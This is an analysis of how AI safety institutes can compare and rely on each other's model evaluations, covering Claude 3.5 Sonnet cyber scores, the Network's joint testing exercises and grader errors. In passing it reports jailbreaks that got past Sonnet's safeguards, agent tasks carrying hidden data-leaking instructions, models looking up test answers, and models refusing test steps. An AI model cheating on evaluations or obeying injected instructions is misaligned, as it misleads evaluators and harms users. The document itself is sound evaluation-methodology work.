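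In the other areas, both institutes ran tests and published results. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary", which is the best argument that the institutes relied on each other to some extent. US AISI measured the model's abilities with public tests, while UK AISI used many private tasks. If the institutes had agreed to this split, it would have been a small division of labour, with each leaving out something because the other was covering it. US AISI also reported results for a jailbreak that UK AISI had modified, while UK AISI reported none for it, which suggests such a division.

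This is not enough to show that either institute relied on the other's testing. No published document records that either one dropped a planned test. US AISI was about a year old and had only recently gained access to unreleased models, so it may have used public tests because it had written few of its own. UK AISI may have run the modified jailbreak without reporting it, or thought it less interesting than the others.

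Neither government has published a decision in which it used its partner's result. The only decision on record is the developer's. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) mentions the institutes' testing in one sentence. It then says that Anthropic had itself assessed catastrophic risks and found that its ASL-2 standard, the second level in the company's scale of safety precautions, was still appropriate. Anthropic did not say whether the governments' findings influenced that judgement.

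According to both technical reports, each institute "ran independent tests". The published evidence indicates that the two governments tested in parallel in late 2024 and that neither relied on the other's results.

They had an early chance to do so in the o1 exercise. Both institutes wanted to compare o1 with the upgraded Sonnet, which they had tested only weeks before. Each reported its own Sonnet scores on its own tasks, and neither substituted the other's Sonnet result for one of its own.

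A non-exhaustive search found no later official document in which either institute relied on the other's 2024 results instead of doing its own testing, though an unpublished internal test plan could record such a decision. UK AISI kept its own access to the developers. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

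### What they shared, and what the developers still had to provide

The institutes shared a good deal without relying on each other's results. US AISI adapted its cyber and software tests to run on Inspect, the British testing software, and used the British jailbreaks, so it didn't have to build everything itself and could start from an attack that had already worked on an earlier Sonnet. Staff from both institutes also discussed their methods and what the findings meant, and they published a joint report on each model.

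Most of these savings went to the institutes, mainly the newer one. Anthropic and OpenAI each still had to give two governments access to an unreleased model and work with two teams of testers. US AISI's safeguard grader ran on an unreleased "helpful only" version of the upgraded Sonnet. A developer would probably worry more about handing over a model like that than about extra correspondence.

The developers may have saved some time. Both institutes tested each model and delivered their findings before its release, and if they worked simultaneously, the second institute need not have added delay. They could also compare findings before talking to the developer, which might have spared its staff some repeated questions. The reports do not confirm either benefit.

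Besides the two government institutes, METR independently assessed the upgraded Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. If one of the institutes had not taken part, Anthropic would still have worked with two outside organisations.

### What another government could have done with the results

In November 2024, a third government with a small institute of its own might have read the Sonnet report to decide which tests it could skip. In a disclaimer at the start, US AISI and UK AISI warned that their results should not be read as showing whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a few areas for a short time, with methods that were still changing, and an updated version of the model might produce different findings.

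The Americans and British reported what Sonnet did in certain tests and left others to judge how dangerous it was, so an official could not tell a minister that they had cleared it. That judgement depends partly on things the tests did not measure, such as who is likely to misuse the model and what other defences would stop them, and these could easily differ between countries.

Some findings are easier to use than others, despite the disclaimer. When a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, or that an attack gets past its safeguards, another government can act on the result without repeating the test, as long as it trusts the testers and the developer releases the same version. UK AISI concluded that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, and a third government would have learned little from spending a week reaching the same conclusion.

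A low score is much less reliable than a high one. Both institutes spent far less on each task than a person would have cost, and they warned that the results might understate what the models could achieve. They also expected ordinary users to find better techniques after release. If Sonnet failed a task in October 2024, it might have succeeded with more attempts or better tools. A government could reasonably drop a test after a partner reports worrying results, but it should be slower to do so when the results are reassuring.

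It would also need to see the test record, because the published reports contain small inconsistencies that an outsider can't resolve with certainty from the reports alone. The o1 report's summary gives the model 46% on one level of the British cyber tasks, which would match the upgraded Sonnet's score, but the detailed results give 36%. The 36% figure is probably right, because the institutes used it in their public summary. The same report describes nine American machine learning tasks, but its table has scores for only eight, and the averages match those eight.

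Even a single institute's scores for the same model could change between reports. On MLAgentBench, US AISI scored the upgraded Sonnet at 57% in November and 49% in December, after changing the number of attempts, the limits on each attempt and the set of tasks. With so few tasks, chance alone could explain the difference. A government that compared Sonnet's November score with o1's 48% in December would have thought Sonnet was well ahead, although US AISI's own comparison showed the two models almost level.

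If one institute's results can mislead in this way, comparing results from two institutes is even harder. The cyber tests of Sonnet best show the added difficulty, because both institutes gave the model the same general kind of hacking challenges and published their scores.

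## Checking whether two institutes' results are comparable

The American and British cyber test results available in November 2024 showed similar scores for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet but ranked it differently against older models. It solved 32.5% of tasks in the American tests, compared with 35% for the best older model. On British tasks of "apprentice" difficulty, it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best older model.

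Before choosing between these results, the official would need to check how comparable they are, meaning how far they measure the same thing and can be read on the same scale.

### From percentages to tasks

US AISI set 40 tasks, so 32.5% is 13 tasks and 35% is 14. UK AISI had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% is five tasks and 29% is four. The new Sonnet was one task behind in US AISI's test and one task ahead in UK AISI's.

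Both institutes used Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. The public summary by US AISI and UK AISI does not mention that the model had ten attempts, so a reader could easily think it solved a third of the tasks on the first try. Its average success rate on a single attempt, called Pass@1, was 26.5% on the American tasks.

The new Sonnet had the highest Pass@1 score in the American test. About 106 of its 400 attempts succeeded, against 103 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 101 for the June version of Sonnet. The better measure depends on the threat. Pass@10 suits an attacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked and can easily try again, while Pass@1 fits better if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

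The task-by-task scores from US AISI and UK AISI show that the Pass@10 gap was only one task. The June Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 tasks, including all 13 that the new Sonnet solved. Each solved its extra task in only one of ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so the gap could easily have vanished in another run.

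A month later, in the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI reported different scores for the same models on the same 40 American tasks. The new Sonnet now solved 14 and the June version 13. The British scores had changed too, and the new Sonnet now solved six of 13 apprentice-level tasks (46%). In November, it had led the June version by one task in the British test, probably because the June version failed a task called SQL Injection 3. By December, the June version had solved that task too.

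Some of this was probably luck. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing test scores, warns that a model's scores from two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. But the institutes had also adapted their agents to o1, and UK AISI had changed a confusing prompt. In November they had tested a pre-release version of Sonnet, and this time they used the released version through Amazon's cloud service. The published scores don't show how much each change mattered.

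### Working out the standard error

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the institute had picked different tasks of the same kind. To calculate it, the institutes took the standard deviation of the scores on individual tasks and divided it by the square root of the number of tasks. Under Pass@10 each task scores either 1 or 0, which gives a simple formula, where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks:

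standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, for the American test and √(0.357 × 0.643 / 14), or about 13 points, for the British one. Two standard errors either way gives a rough 95% range of 18% to 47% for the American score and 10% to 61% for the British score, although the method is crude with only 14 tasks. The models were 2.5 points apart on the American test and 7 points apart on the British one.

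More tasks would reduce the standard error, but slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test, on which the score of a model that gets half the questions right still has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

When two models have attempted the same tasks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing their results question by question instead of comparing their averages. By Pass@10, the new and June versions of Sonnet had the same result on 39 of the 40 American tasks. Treating their scores as unrelated gives a standard error of about 10 points for the gap between them, but comparing them task by task cuts this to about 2.5 points. The gap is also 2.5 points, so even the task-by-task comparison gives little reason to think that either model was better.

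An official can do this calculation only with results for individual tasks, which US AISI published in full and UK AISI did not. Nor can an official use it to compare one institute's scores with the other's, because the two institutes apparently had no tasks in common.

The standard error applies to hacking tasks in general, not just the 40 that US AISI used. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, calls accuracy on tasks in general "generalized accuracy" and accuracy on a fixed set of tasks "benchmark accuracy". Benchmark accuracy has less uncertainty, but a government worried about attackers needs generalized accuracy. US AISI and UK AISI also warned that their error bars did not reflect how the scores might change with a different agent design.

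### Comparing the methods line by line

The table compares the two cyber tests of the upgraded Sonnet, as the institutes described them in November 2024.

| | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 public challenges from Cybench, a collection drawn from four hacking competitions | 15 public challenges from the CSAW competition and 32 private ones |
| Skills | Mostly finding and exploiting weaknesses in software | The same, plus network operations, operating systems, and planning and carrying out attacks |
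| Difficulty | The time the first human team took to solve each task | Expert reviewers' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6 |
| Comparison models | June Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview | June Sonnet and GPT-4o |
| Prompts | Not described | Minimal, often little more than where to look for the flag |
| Attempts per task | Ten | Ten |
| Limit on each attempt | 100 messages | Not given |
| Answers corrected by hand | None reported | Correct flags submitted in the wrong format |
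| Expert probing | None reported | Three tasks |

The institutes' tests had more in common than the table suggests. Both institutes used the same basic agent design and the same setting for randomness, and gave the model similar tools. Both also used Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and scored the model only on whether it found the flag.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that testers should always score every model's answers by the same rules, but may vary prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. The guidance is mainly for simpler tests than these, though it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. By this standard, the different prompts did not rule out comparing the two cyber results, but an official would need to know what the differences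 were.

The headline scores are similar largely by chance. The American 32.5% covers tasks of every difficulty, while the British 36% covers only one level. The new Sonnet also solved 90% of UK AISI's 29 easier tasks, which the institute rated as suitable for someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security. If each task was counted at only one difficulty level, the model solved at least 31 of the 47 British tasks, which is about two-thirds, or twice the American score.

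There is also no way to convert one difficulty scale into the other. UK AISI defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In the American test, the new Sonnet solved 10 of the 12 tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 20 minutes, and only three of the other 28. Nobody has published which Cybench tasks an apprentice could do.

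Both scales of task difficulty are also rough. UK AISI's reviewers did not rate the tasks blind. The new Sonnet solved an American task that took the fastest team 75 minutes but failed two that took nine minutes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by the British and American institutes, suggests reading the transcripts when a model solves harder tasks and fails easier ones.

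Only US AISI included o1-preview as a comparison model in its cyber test, but the two institutes' rankings would have conflicted without it. Both institutes tested the June Sonnet, which tied with o1-preview in the American test.

The choice of tasks can matter a great deal, as UK AISI's tasks separated GPT-4o from the new Sonnet far more clearly than US AISI's did. By Pass@10, GPT-4o solved 12 of US AISI's tasks, only one fewer than the new Sonnet. It solved none of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, while the new Sonnet solved five. Both institutes had tuned their agents mainly to the two Sonnet models, so GPT-4o might have done better with an agent built for it.

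Models may also have seen the answers to public tasks during training. UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private tasks, which is consistent with this, but it had too few tasks to be sure of the cause. Models can also look up answers during a test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that models did so successfully in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs. The cases CAISI identified involved newer OpenAI models and neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so looking up answers probably did not affect the 2024 comparison. CAISI also found that some agents had come across a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

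The missing British message limit could matter a great deal or hardly at all. When US AISI counted only successes within 50 messages, the new Sonnet's Pass@1 score fell by less than one point, but with a limit of 15, every model did much worse. In December, o1 kept solving tasks after the other models had levelled off, so a limit that is high enough for one model may be too low to show all of another's ability.

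UK AISI's manual corrections were sensible, because a model that finds the flag has solved the task even if it formats the answer badly. But the institute did not publish how many answers it corrected, and with a gap of one task, a single correction could have decided which model came first. It also fixed faults in its software after running the full test, which raised performance.

### What each result can support

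An official who saw only the American result could reasonably conclude that the new Sonnet was about as good at these challenges as models that anyone could already use. That would help the official judge whether the release would give hackers a new ability, but it would be little help in judging how well the model could move through a network, because Cybench mostly tests other skills.

The British result would give the official a fuller picture of what the model could do. On network operations, the new Sonnet solved 13 of 18 easier tasks and none of the four harder ones. UK AISI's specialists also tried to find out how much human help the model would need on three tasks it had failed. In one, it found all the devices on a network and worked out a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. In another, it failed to write a working attack even after a specialist gave it the right strategy and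 some of the code. These findings are probably more useful than the 36%, since they suggest that an unskilled user could not have got the model past these obstacles with a few hints.

But the British result alone could not show whether the new Sonnet was ahead of the best models then available, because UK AISI had left o1-preview out.

Together, the two results show that the new Sonnet had no clear lead over the June version on two separate sets of hacking tasks. They also show that its success fell steeply as tasks got harder, under two unrelated ways of rating difficulty. So an official could be more confident that neither pattern came from one institute's choice of tasks. But the findings were not fully independent, because the institutes shared an agent design. If that design held the model back, both scores would be too low and their agreement would be misleading.

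Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, as would adding 13 of 40 to five of 14 and reporting 18 of 54. Either result would measure performance on a mix of tasks that nobody had chosen for a reason.

### Why different tests can be worth more than identical ones

If UK AISI had run the same 40 Cybench tasks as US AISI, it would have learned whether a second team got the same score and might have caught a mistake. But most of the 7-point standard error comes from the choice of tasks, so rerunning the same ones would barely have reduced it. Adding 40 new tasks of the same kind would have cut it to about 5 points. New tasks can also cover skills that the first set missed, and leaked answers to one set will not affect results on the other.

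The drawback of using different tests is that when their results differ, it is hard to find out why. If the new Sonnet had done very well in London and badly in Washington, an official could not have told whether the tasks, the prompts or a software fault was responsible. Because identical tests are better for checking a partner's work and different ones for learning about a model, two institutes could share a small set of tasks and choose the rest separately.

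The institutes later tried a more unified approach when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a single set of results. On 41 public tasks about turning software weaknesses into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, scored 24%. The institutes showed 95% ranges and placed the models on a common scale of cyber ability, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3 had a wider range than the other models because its position on the scale depended on that one set of tasks.

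This is much easier for an official to read than the two sets of scores from 2024. But the institutes did not publish separate scores, so a third government cannot tell whether they would have reached the same result independently.

### A checklist for reading a partner's result

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, advises testers to publish the purpose of a test, its methods, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest have more to do with trust than with comparability, but the other items can be turned into six questions for a government that receives a partner's score.

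1. What question was the partner trying to answer? A test of whether a model is better than its rivals may not show how much it would help a beginner. Officials should write down their own question before they look at the score.
2. What were the tasks? Check the skills they cover, how difficult they are and whether the answers are public, then turn the percentages into counts. This can reveal errors. The o1 report gives o1 a score of 36% on 13 apprentice-level tasks, but four tasks would be 31% and five would be 38%.
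3. How did the testers bring out the model's ability? Look for the prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits, and for anything that the testers changed or corrected along the way.
4. Which models did the partner use for comparison, and did it put the same effort into each of them? A new model may look impressive only because the best existing one was left out.
5. How uncertain is the score? Calculate the standard error if the partner hasn't given it, and ask for results on individual tasks before reading anything into a small gap.
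6. Which version of the model did the partner test, through which service, and with which safeguards switched on? The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different abilities.

A government can ask for details that the published report leaves out. ISED suggests that testers could give trusted governments details that would be unsafe to release to everyone. UK AISI's message limit and the number of flags it corrected by hand do not seem sensitive, and an ally could have asked for both.

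## Repeating another institute's test: the Network's joint exercises

Before an ally asks for details such as a message limit or a count of corrected answers, it would help to know how much they can change a score. The best evidence comes from three exercises that Network members carried out between October 2024 and July 2025. In each, several institutes worked on the same tests of the same models. Most of the models were open, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the institutes could swap code and transcripts without asking a developer.

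### One model and three sets of scores

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, American and British testers worked with Singapore's institute to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The Americans and British were also testing Sonnet at the time. For the joint exercise, the three teams used UK AISI's Inspect and Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that Singapore uses (it has no connection with the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Both tools put questions to a model, record its answers and score them.

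The table shows the scores on two public tests, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Test | US AISI | UK AISI | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging |
| SQuAD2.0: reading comprehension, with some unanswerable questions | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.5 |

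On the maths test, all three institutes showed Llama eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score stayed a little lower, perhaps because UK AISI had used different examples.

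A fault like this is easy to miss because nothing crashes. The software marks a right answer wrong, or cuts the model off before it reaches one, so the model looks less able than it is. That hardly matters in a test of school maths, but in a test of hacking or biology the same fault would make a dangerous model look safer.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on the reading test. UK AISI gave basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore added four examples. US AISI also gave no examples, but it had the model reason step by step and spent extra time writing more detailed instructions. The model scored more than nine points higher in US AISI's test than in UK AISI's. Because US AISI changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the scores don't show how much each contributed.

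Neither score is wrong. The British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to what the model can do with some effort. But the margins of error don't reflect this gap, probably because they cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. An official who received only the British result would have seen a precise-looking 73.3 ± 0.4 and would not have known from it that another team had got 82.7 from the same model.

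### Where automatic graders and human reviewers disagreed

US AISI also ran a test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Language became the main subject of the second exercise, which finished in February 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would give harmful answers in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members translated more than 6,000 of them, and Singapore ran them on the models. Another AI model then graded each answer as acceptable or not, and staff at the institutes graded the same answers in languages they knew. Most institutes therefore repeated only the grading. Japan and Australia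 also reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts, but the exercise's general findings do not compare their scores with Singapore's.

Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, averaged over the languages. The grading model's marks differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they differed on 5% or less.

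Usually the grader had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted this because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the level of detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

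The Japanese results show that a high overall rate of agreement can be misleading. On one set of 400 prompts, the automatic grader and the human reviewers disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable for only 10% of one model's answers and 5% of the other's. But the grader missed 40 of the 81 answers that the reviewers rejected from the first model, and 19 of the 30 they rejected from the second. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted, so all its mistakes made the models look safer. A government that relied on the automatic grades would have concluded that 10% of the first model's answers were unacceptable, when the reviewers had rejected 20%.

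The human marks had weaknesses too. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had written an answer and how the grader had marked it. One person marked all the Telugu answers. Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and at least one changed their mind on a second reading.

The questions also differed slightly between languages. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds more innocent. The Canadian team found that a prompt about pirating a T. S. Eliot poem no longer tested anything, because his work is out of copyright in Canada. These differences in language and law are another reason for some national testing.

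In the exercise's smaller cyber strand, only one institute ran the tests. After members had agreed on the prompts and settings, UK AISI tested Mistral Large on the Cybench hacking challenges and a private French set. Other members then studied the results by reading the transcripts in Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their results, as they had in November.

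This is the closest the Network has come to practising reliance on a partner's evaluation. An institute can check a partner's work by reading its transcripts, without access to the model, so the developer would not have to handle a second access request. But that summary contains no cyber scores, so an outsider cannot tell whether those who read the transcripts would have reached the British conclusions.

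### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every Network member except the United States.

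Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools to carry them out. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. In a third group, the request was vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed. Human reviewers decided whether the model had passed each task. The table gives the pass rates for four languages, with the averages and lowest scores across all nine languages.

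| Language | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Average of all nine | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest of all nine | 33% | 14% |

With 156 tasks, a score of 57% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the larger model's gap between English and French may well be due to chance. The French team also gives the larger model's English score as 60%, without explaining the difference.

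These percentages are hard to interpret as measures of safety, because an agent could fail either by doing any part of a harmful task or by refusing a harmless one. In some cases it also failed if it could not use the tools. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expected agents to become less safe in the language as they became more capable. A partner's good result could therefore go out of date as soon as a more capable model appears.

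The French team recommended looking at each kind of task separately. On harmless tasks without a hidden instruction, the larger model passed 72% of the time in English and 52% in French. But on privacy tasks with a hidden instruction, it passed 84% of the time in English and 92% in French, a reversal that an overall score would hide.

Two other models graded the agents, and they did worse than the grader in the second exercise, although the tasks and models were different. The larger one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. This time Singapore kept the graders' verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid swaying the reviewers. The graders were usually too lenient, and they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans, so a government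 could not correct for the error by taking a few points off every score.

### Which settings mattered

UK AISI led the third exercise's cyber tests and ran them with Australia and the EU AI Office. They tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 mostly easier ones from the InterCode collection. The Cybench software came from CAISI, although the United States was not among the named participants.

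The testers gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time. Temperature, the first setting in the table, controls how random a model's output is.

| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39%, while Model F's changed much less |
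| Attempts | Up to ten per task | The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off |
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Two versions with more instructions on reasoning | On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F from 56.5% to 50.8% at worst |
| Tools | One of the two main programming tools removed | Slightly lower scores, because the agents usually found a way round |

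Only temperature had a statistically significant effect, and only on Model E. The choice of test mattered far more than any setting. Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode tasks but only about 10% of Cybench tasks in the same runs.

The closing summary of the cyber findings states that Model F was the one sensitive to temperature. This is almost certainly an error, because the detailed results all show that it was Model E. An official who read only the summary would have concluded the opposite of what the testers found.

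The results for repeated attempts matter most to a government that plans to retest a sample of its partner's work. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model F did the same on 45. If an institute tried one of these tasks once and got a different result from its partner, it would learn very little. It would need about five attempts at each task and should compare success rates instead of single results.

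Retesting can also repeat a partner's mistakes. One InterCode task gave the agent the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A stronger model might have worked round many of these faults, but Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be too low.

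### What the members now agree on

Members drew on this work at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should match their elicitation to that purpose, check the quality of their results, and report each evaluation separately. They should also explain the main findings in plain language, state the uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures.

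Much of this is uncontroversial, but some of it would have helped in the exercises. Stating whether a test is meant to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance would explain most of the gap on the reading test. Members did not agree on what information evaluators should share, and that question matters more to a government that wants to rely on someone else's test.

The members of the Network (NAAIMES) filled in the details in their July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its most useful advice for a government in this position is that testers should keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. A partner with these records could find a fault like Singapore's for itself. Testers should also compare their early results with scores published by the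 developer or others, and look into any large difference.

The Network sensibly advises testers to check an automatic grader against human judgement on a representative sample, but it sets no acceptable error rate. Such a sample can also contain too few harmful answers to measure how often the grader misses them. Of 100 typical Japanese answers from the second model, the reviewers would have rejected only seven or eight. A government should ask specifically for this miss rate, and its partner may have to collect extra harmful answers to measure it.

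Like UK AISI, the Network wants testers to practise and score on separate questions. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and 20% to 30% for the final score. On a test the size of Cybench, that would leave 8 to 12 tasks to score, so each one would change the result by at least 8 percentage points. Small tests need another arrangement, such as practice tasks from a different collection.

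The biggest gap in the Network's guidance is that it leaves out agent tests, attacks on safeguards, expert assessments, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It would cover the multiple-choice biology questions in the American and British tests of Sonnet, but not the hacking challenges or jailbreaks. The guidance therefore covers the cheapest tests, and a government would save the least by leaving those to a partner.

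The guidance calls for keeping logs but does not require anyone to hand them over. It also sets no limit on how far apart two institutes' scores can be before the institutes should investigate. Two governments would have to settle both points between themselves.

A search in early December 2026 found no fourth joint exercise and no further guidance from the Network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will turn to agents next. Until they do, the third exercise is the best public evidence on how well institutes can repeat one another's agent tests. This evidence is limited because the main cyber results combine the three institutes' runs and do not show whether each institute got the same baseline score.

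### How much this shows about unreleased models

The institutes ran these exercises in unusually easy conditions. Most of the tasks were public, no launch date was approaching, and the teams could share everything with each other. They still made mistakes that changed scores by several points or more. An institute that has only a few weeks to test an unreleased model probably makes at least as many mistakes, and a partner that sees only the final score is unlikely to find them.

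The size of each effect is much less likely to carry over. Models E and F gained almost nothing from a higher token limit, unlike the newer agents that UK AISI has tested with more computing power. If a government adopted the exercise's limit of 2.5 million tokens for a leading model in late 2026, it could seriously underestimate the danger. A developer can also change an unreleased model during testing, which isn't possible with an open model that an institute has already downloaded.

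Private tasks make repetition harder still, because a partner can't repeat tasks it isn't allowed to see. ISED wants evaluators to keep a large part of their test data private so that developers can't train on it, and thinks the Network's members are well placed to hold that data.

The exercises also provide no evidence on whether UK AISI would get the same result as CAISI, Britain's most important partner, in a modern cyber test. The only questions on which they produced scores from both American and British teams were in school maths and reading comprehension.

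The two institutes could find out with fairly little effort by running a trial on an open model. CAISI would send UK AISI its tasks and code under suitable protection, both would test the model, and they would look into any difference, as the Americans and Singaporeans did in 2024. UK AISI would then have some reason to trust the same code when CAISI used it on an unreleased model. The trial would not reveal problems that appear only with the new model, such as o1's trouble with software tools in December 2024. UK AISI would still need transcripts from the real test to spot those, and CAISI might have classified some of them.

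## Deciding whether to trust a partner's result

If CAISI classifies part of a test record, UK AISI has to take part of the result on trust, as does any ally that gets only a summary. Officials can still have doubts after going through the checklist for reading a score and finding nothing wrong.

The partner may lack skill or time, or the developer may have given it more limited access to the model. Politics or money may have influenced it, or it may have left out its worst findings. Checking each possibility requires different evidence, and institutes currently share only some of it.

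### What could be wrong with a partner's result

A partner's good reputation doesn't guarantee skilled testing, because experienced testers also get misleading scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes a model that did unexpectedly badly on the 40 Cybench hacking tasks. When the testers read the transcripts, they found that the model had sometimes refused to carry out key steps as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only some of the refusals. A government that saw only the score could have mistaken these refusals for inability. The UK AI Security Institute also found refusals, along with faulty tool use, when it reviewed 6,390 of its own transcripts, according to its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

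The best evidence of skill is therefore a record of the partner's own checks, including how many transcripts its staff read, what faults they found and how many days they had. In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES (the Network) advises testers to note every setting they tried and discarded, and to label each log as a debugging, tuning or final run. With those labels, a government relying on the result could see whether the published score came from the final run or from a lucky earlier one. Institutes share some of this information. The American and British reports of 2024 described several faults, but not how long the testers had the models. NIST (2025) encouraged, but did not require, other evaluators to look for cheating in their transcripts and share what they found.

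Even skilled testers can miss weaknesses if they have too little access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. The company gave them prototypes of its safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected.

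To answer this worry, a partner could list the versions it received, the safeguards on each, the dates, and any tests the developer refused to allow. The developer could confirm the list, which would contain few secrets. Published reports include only parts of this information. For example, UK AISI and CAISI disclosed that they had tested American models with safeguards disabled and that Kimi K3's hosting had limited them to a selection of cyber tests, but they did not explain what the hosting had prevented.

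Political pressure is harder to rule out with documents. In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, criticised the secrecy of the White House's model evaluations. It argued that outsiders could suspect cronyism or an ignored serious flaw behind a favourable verdict, and could be similarly suspicious of an unfavourable one. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that anonymous experts and policymakers in Ottawa feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Neither source shows that anyone altered a test result. But politics can also affect who gets to test. The US government asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI and later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

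An American official could have doubts about Britain too. In February 2025, on the day it renamed its institute, the British government announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services (Fortune, 2025). The deal was not exclusive, but it gave the government an interest in good relations with a company whose models it tests. UK AISI also relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so a harsh report on one model could lead the developer to withhold access to the next. There is some evidence against this worry, since UK AISI kept working with Anthropic after publishing its 2024 finding that it could get round Sonnet's safeguards almost every time.

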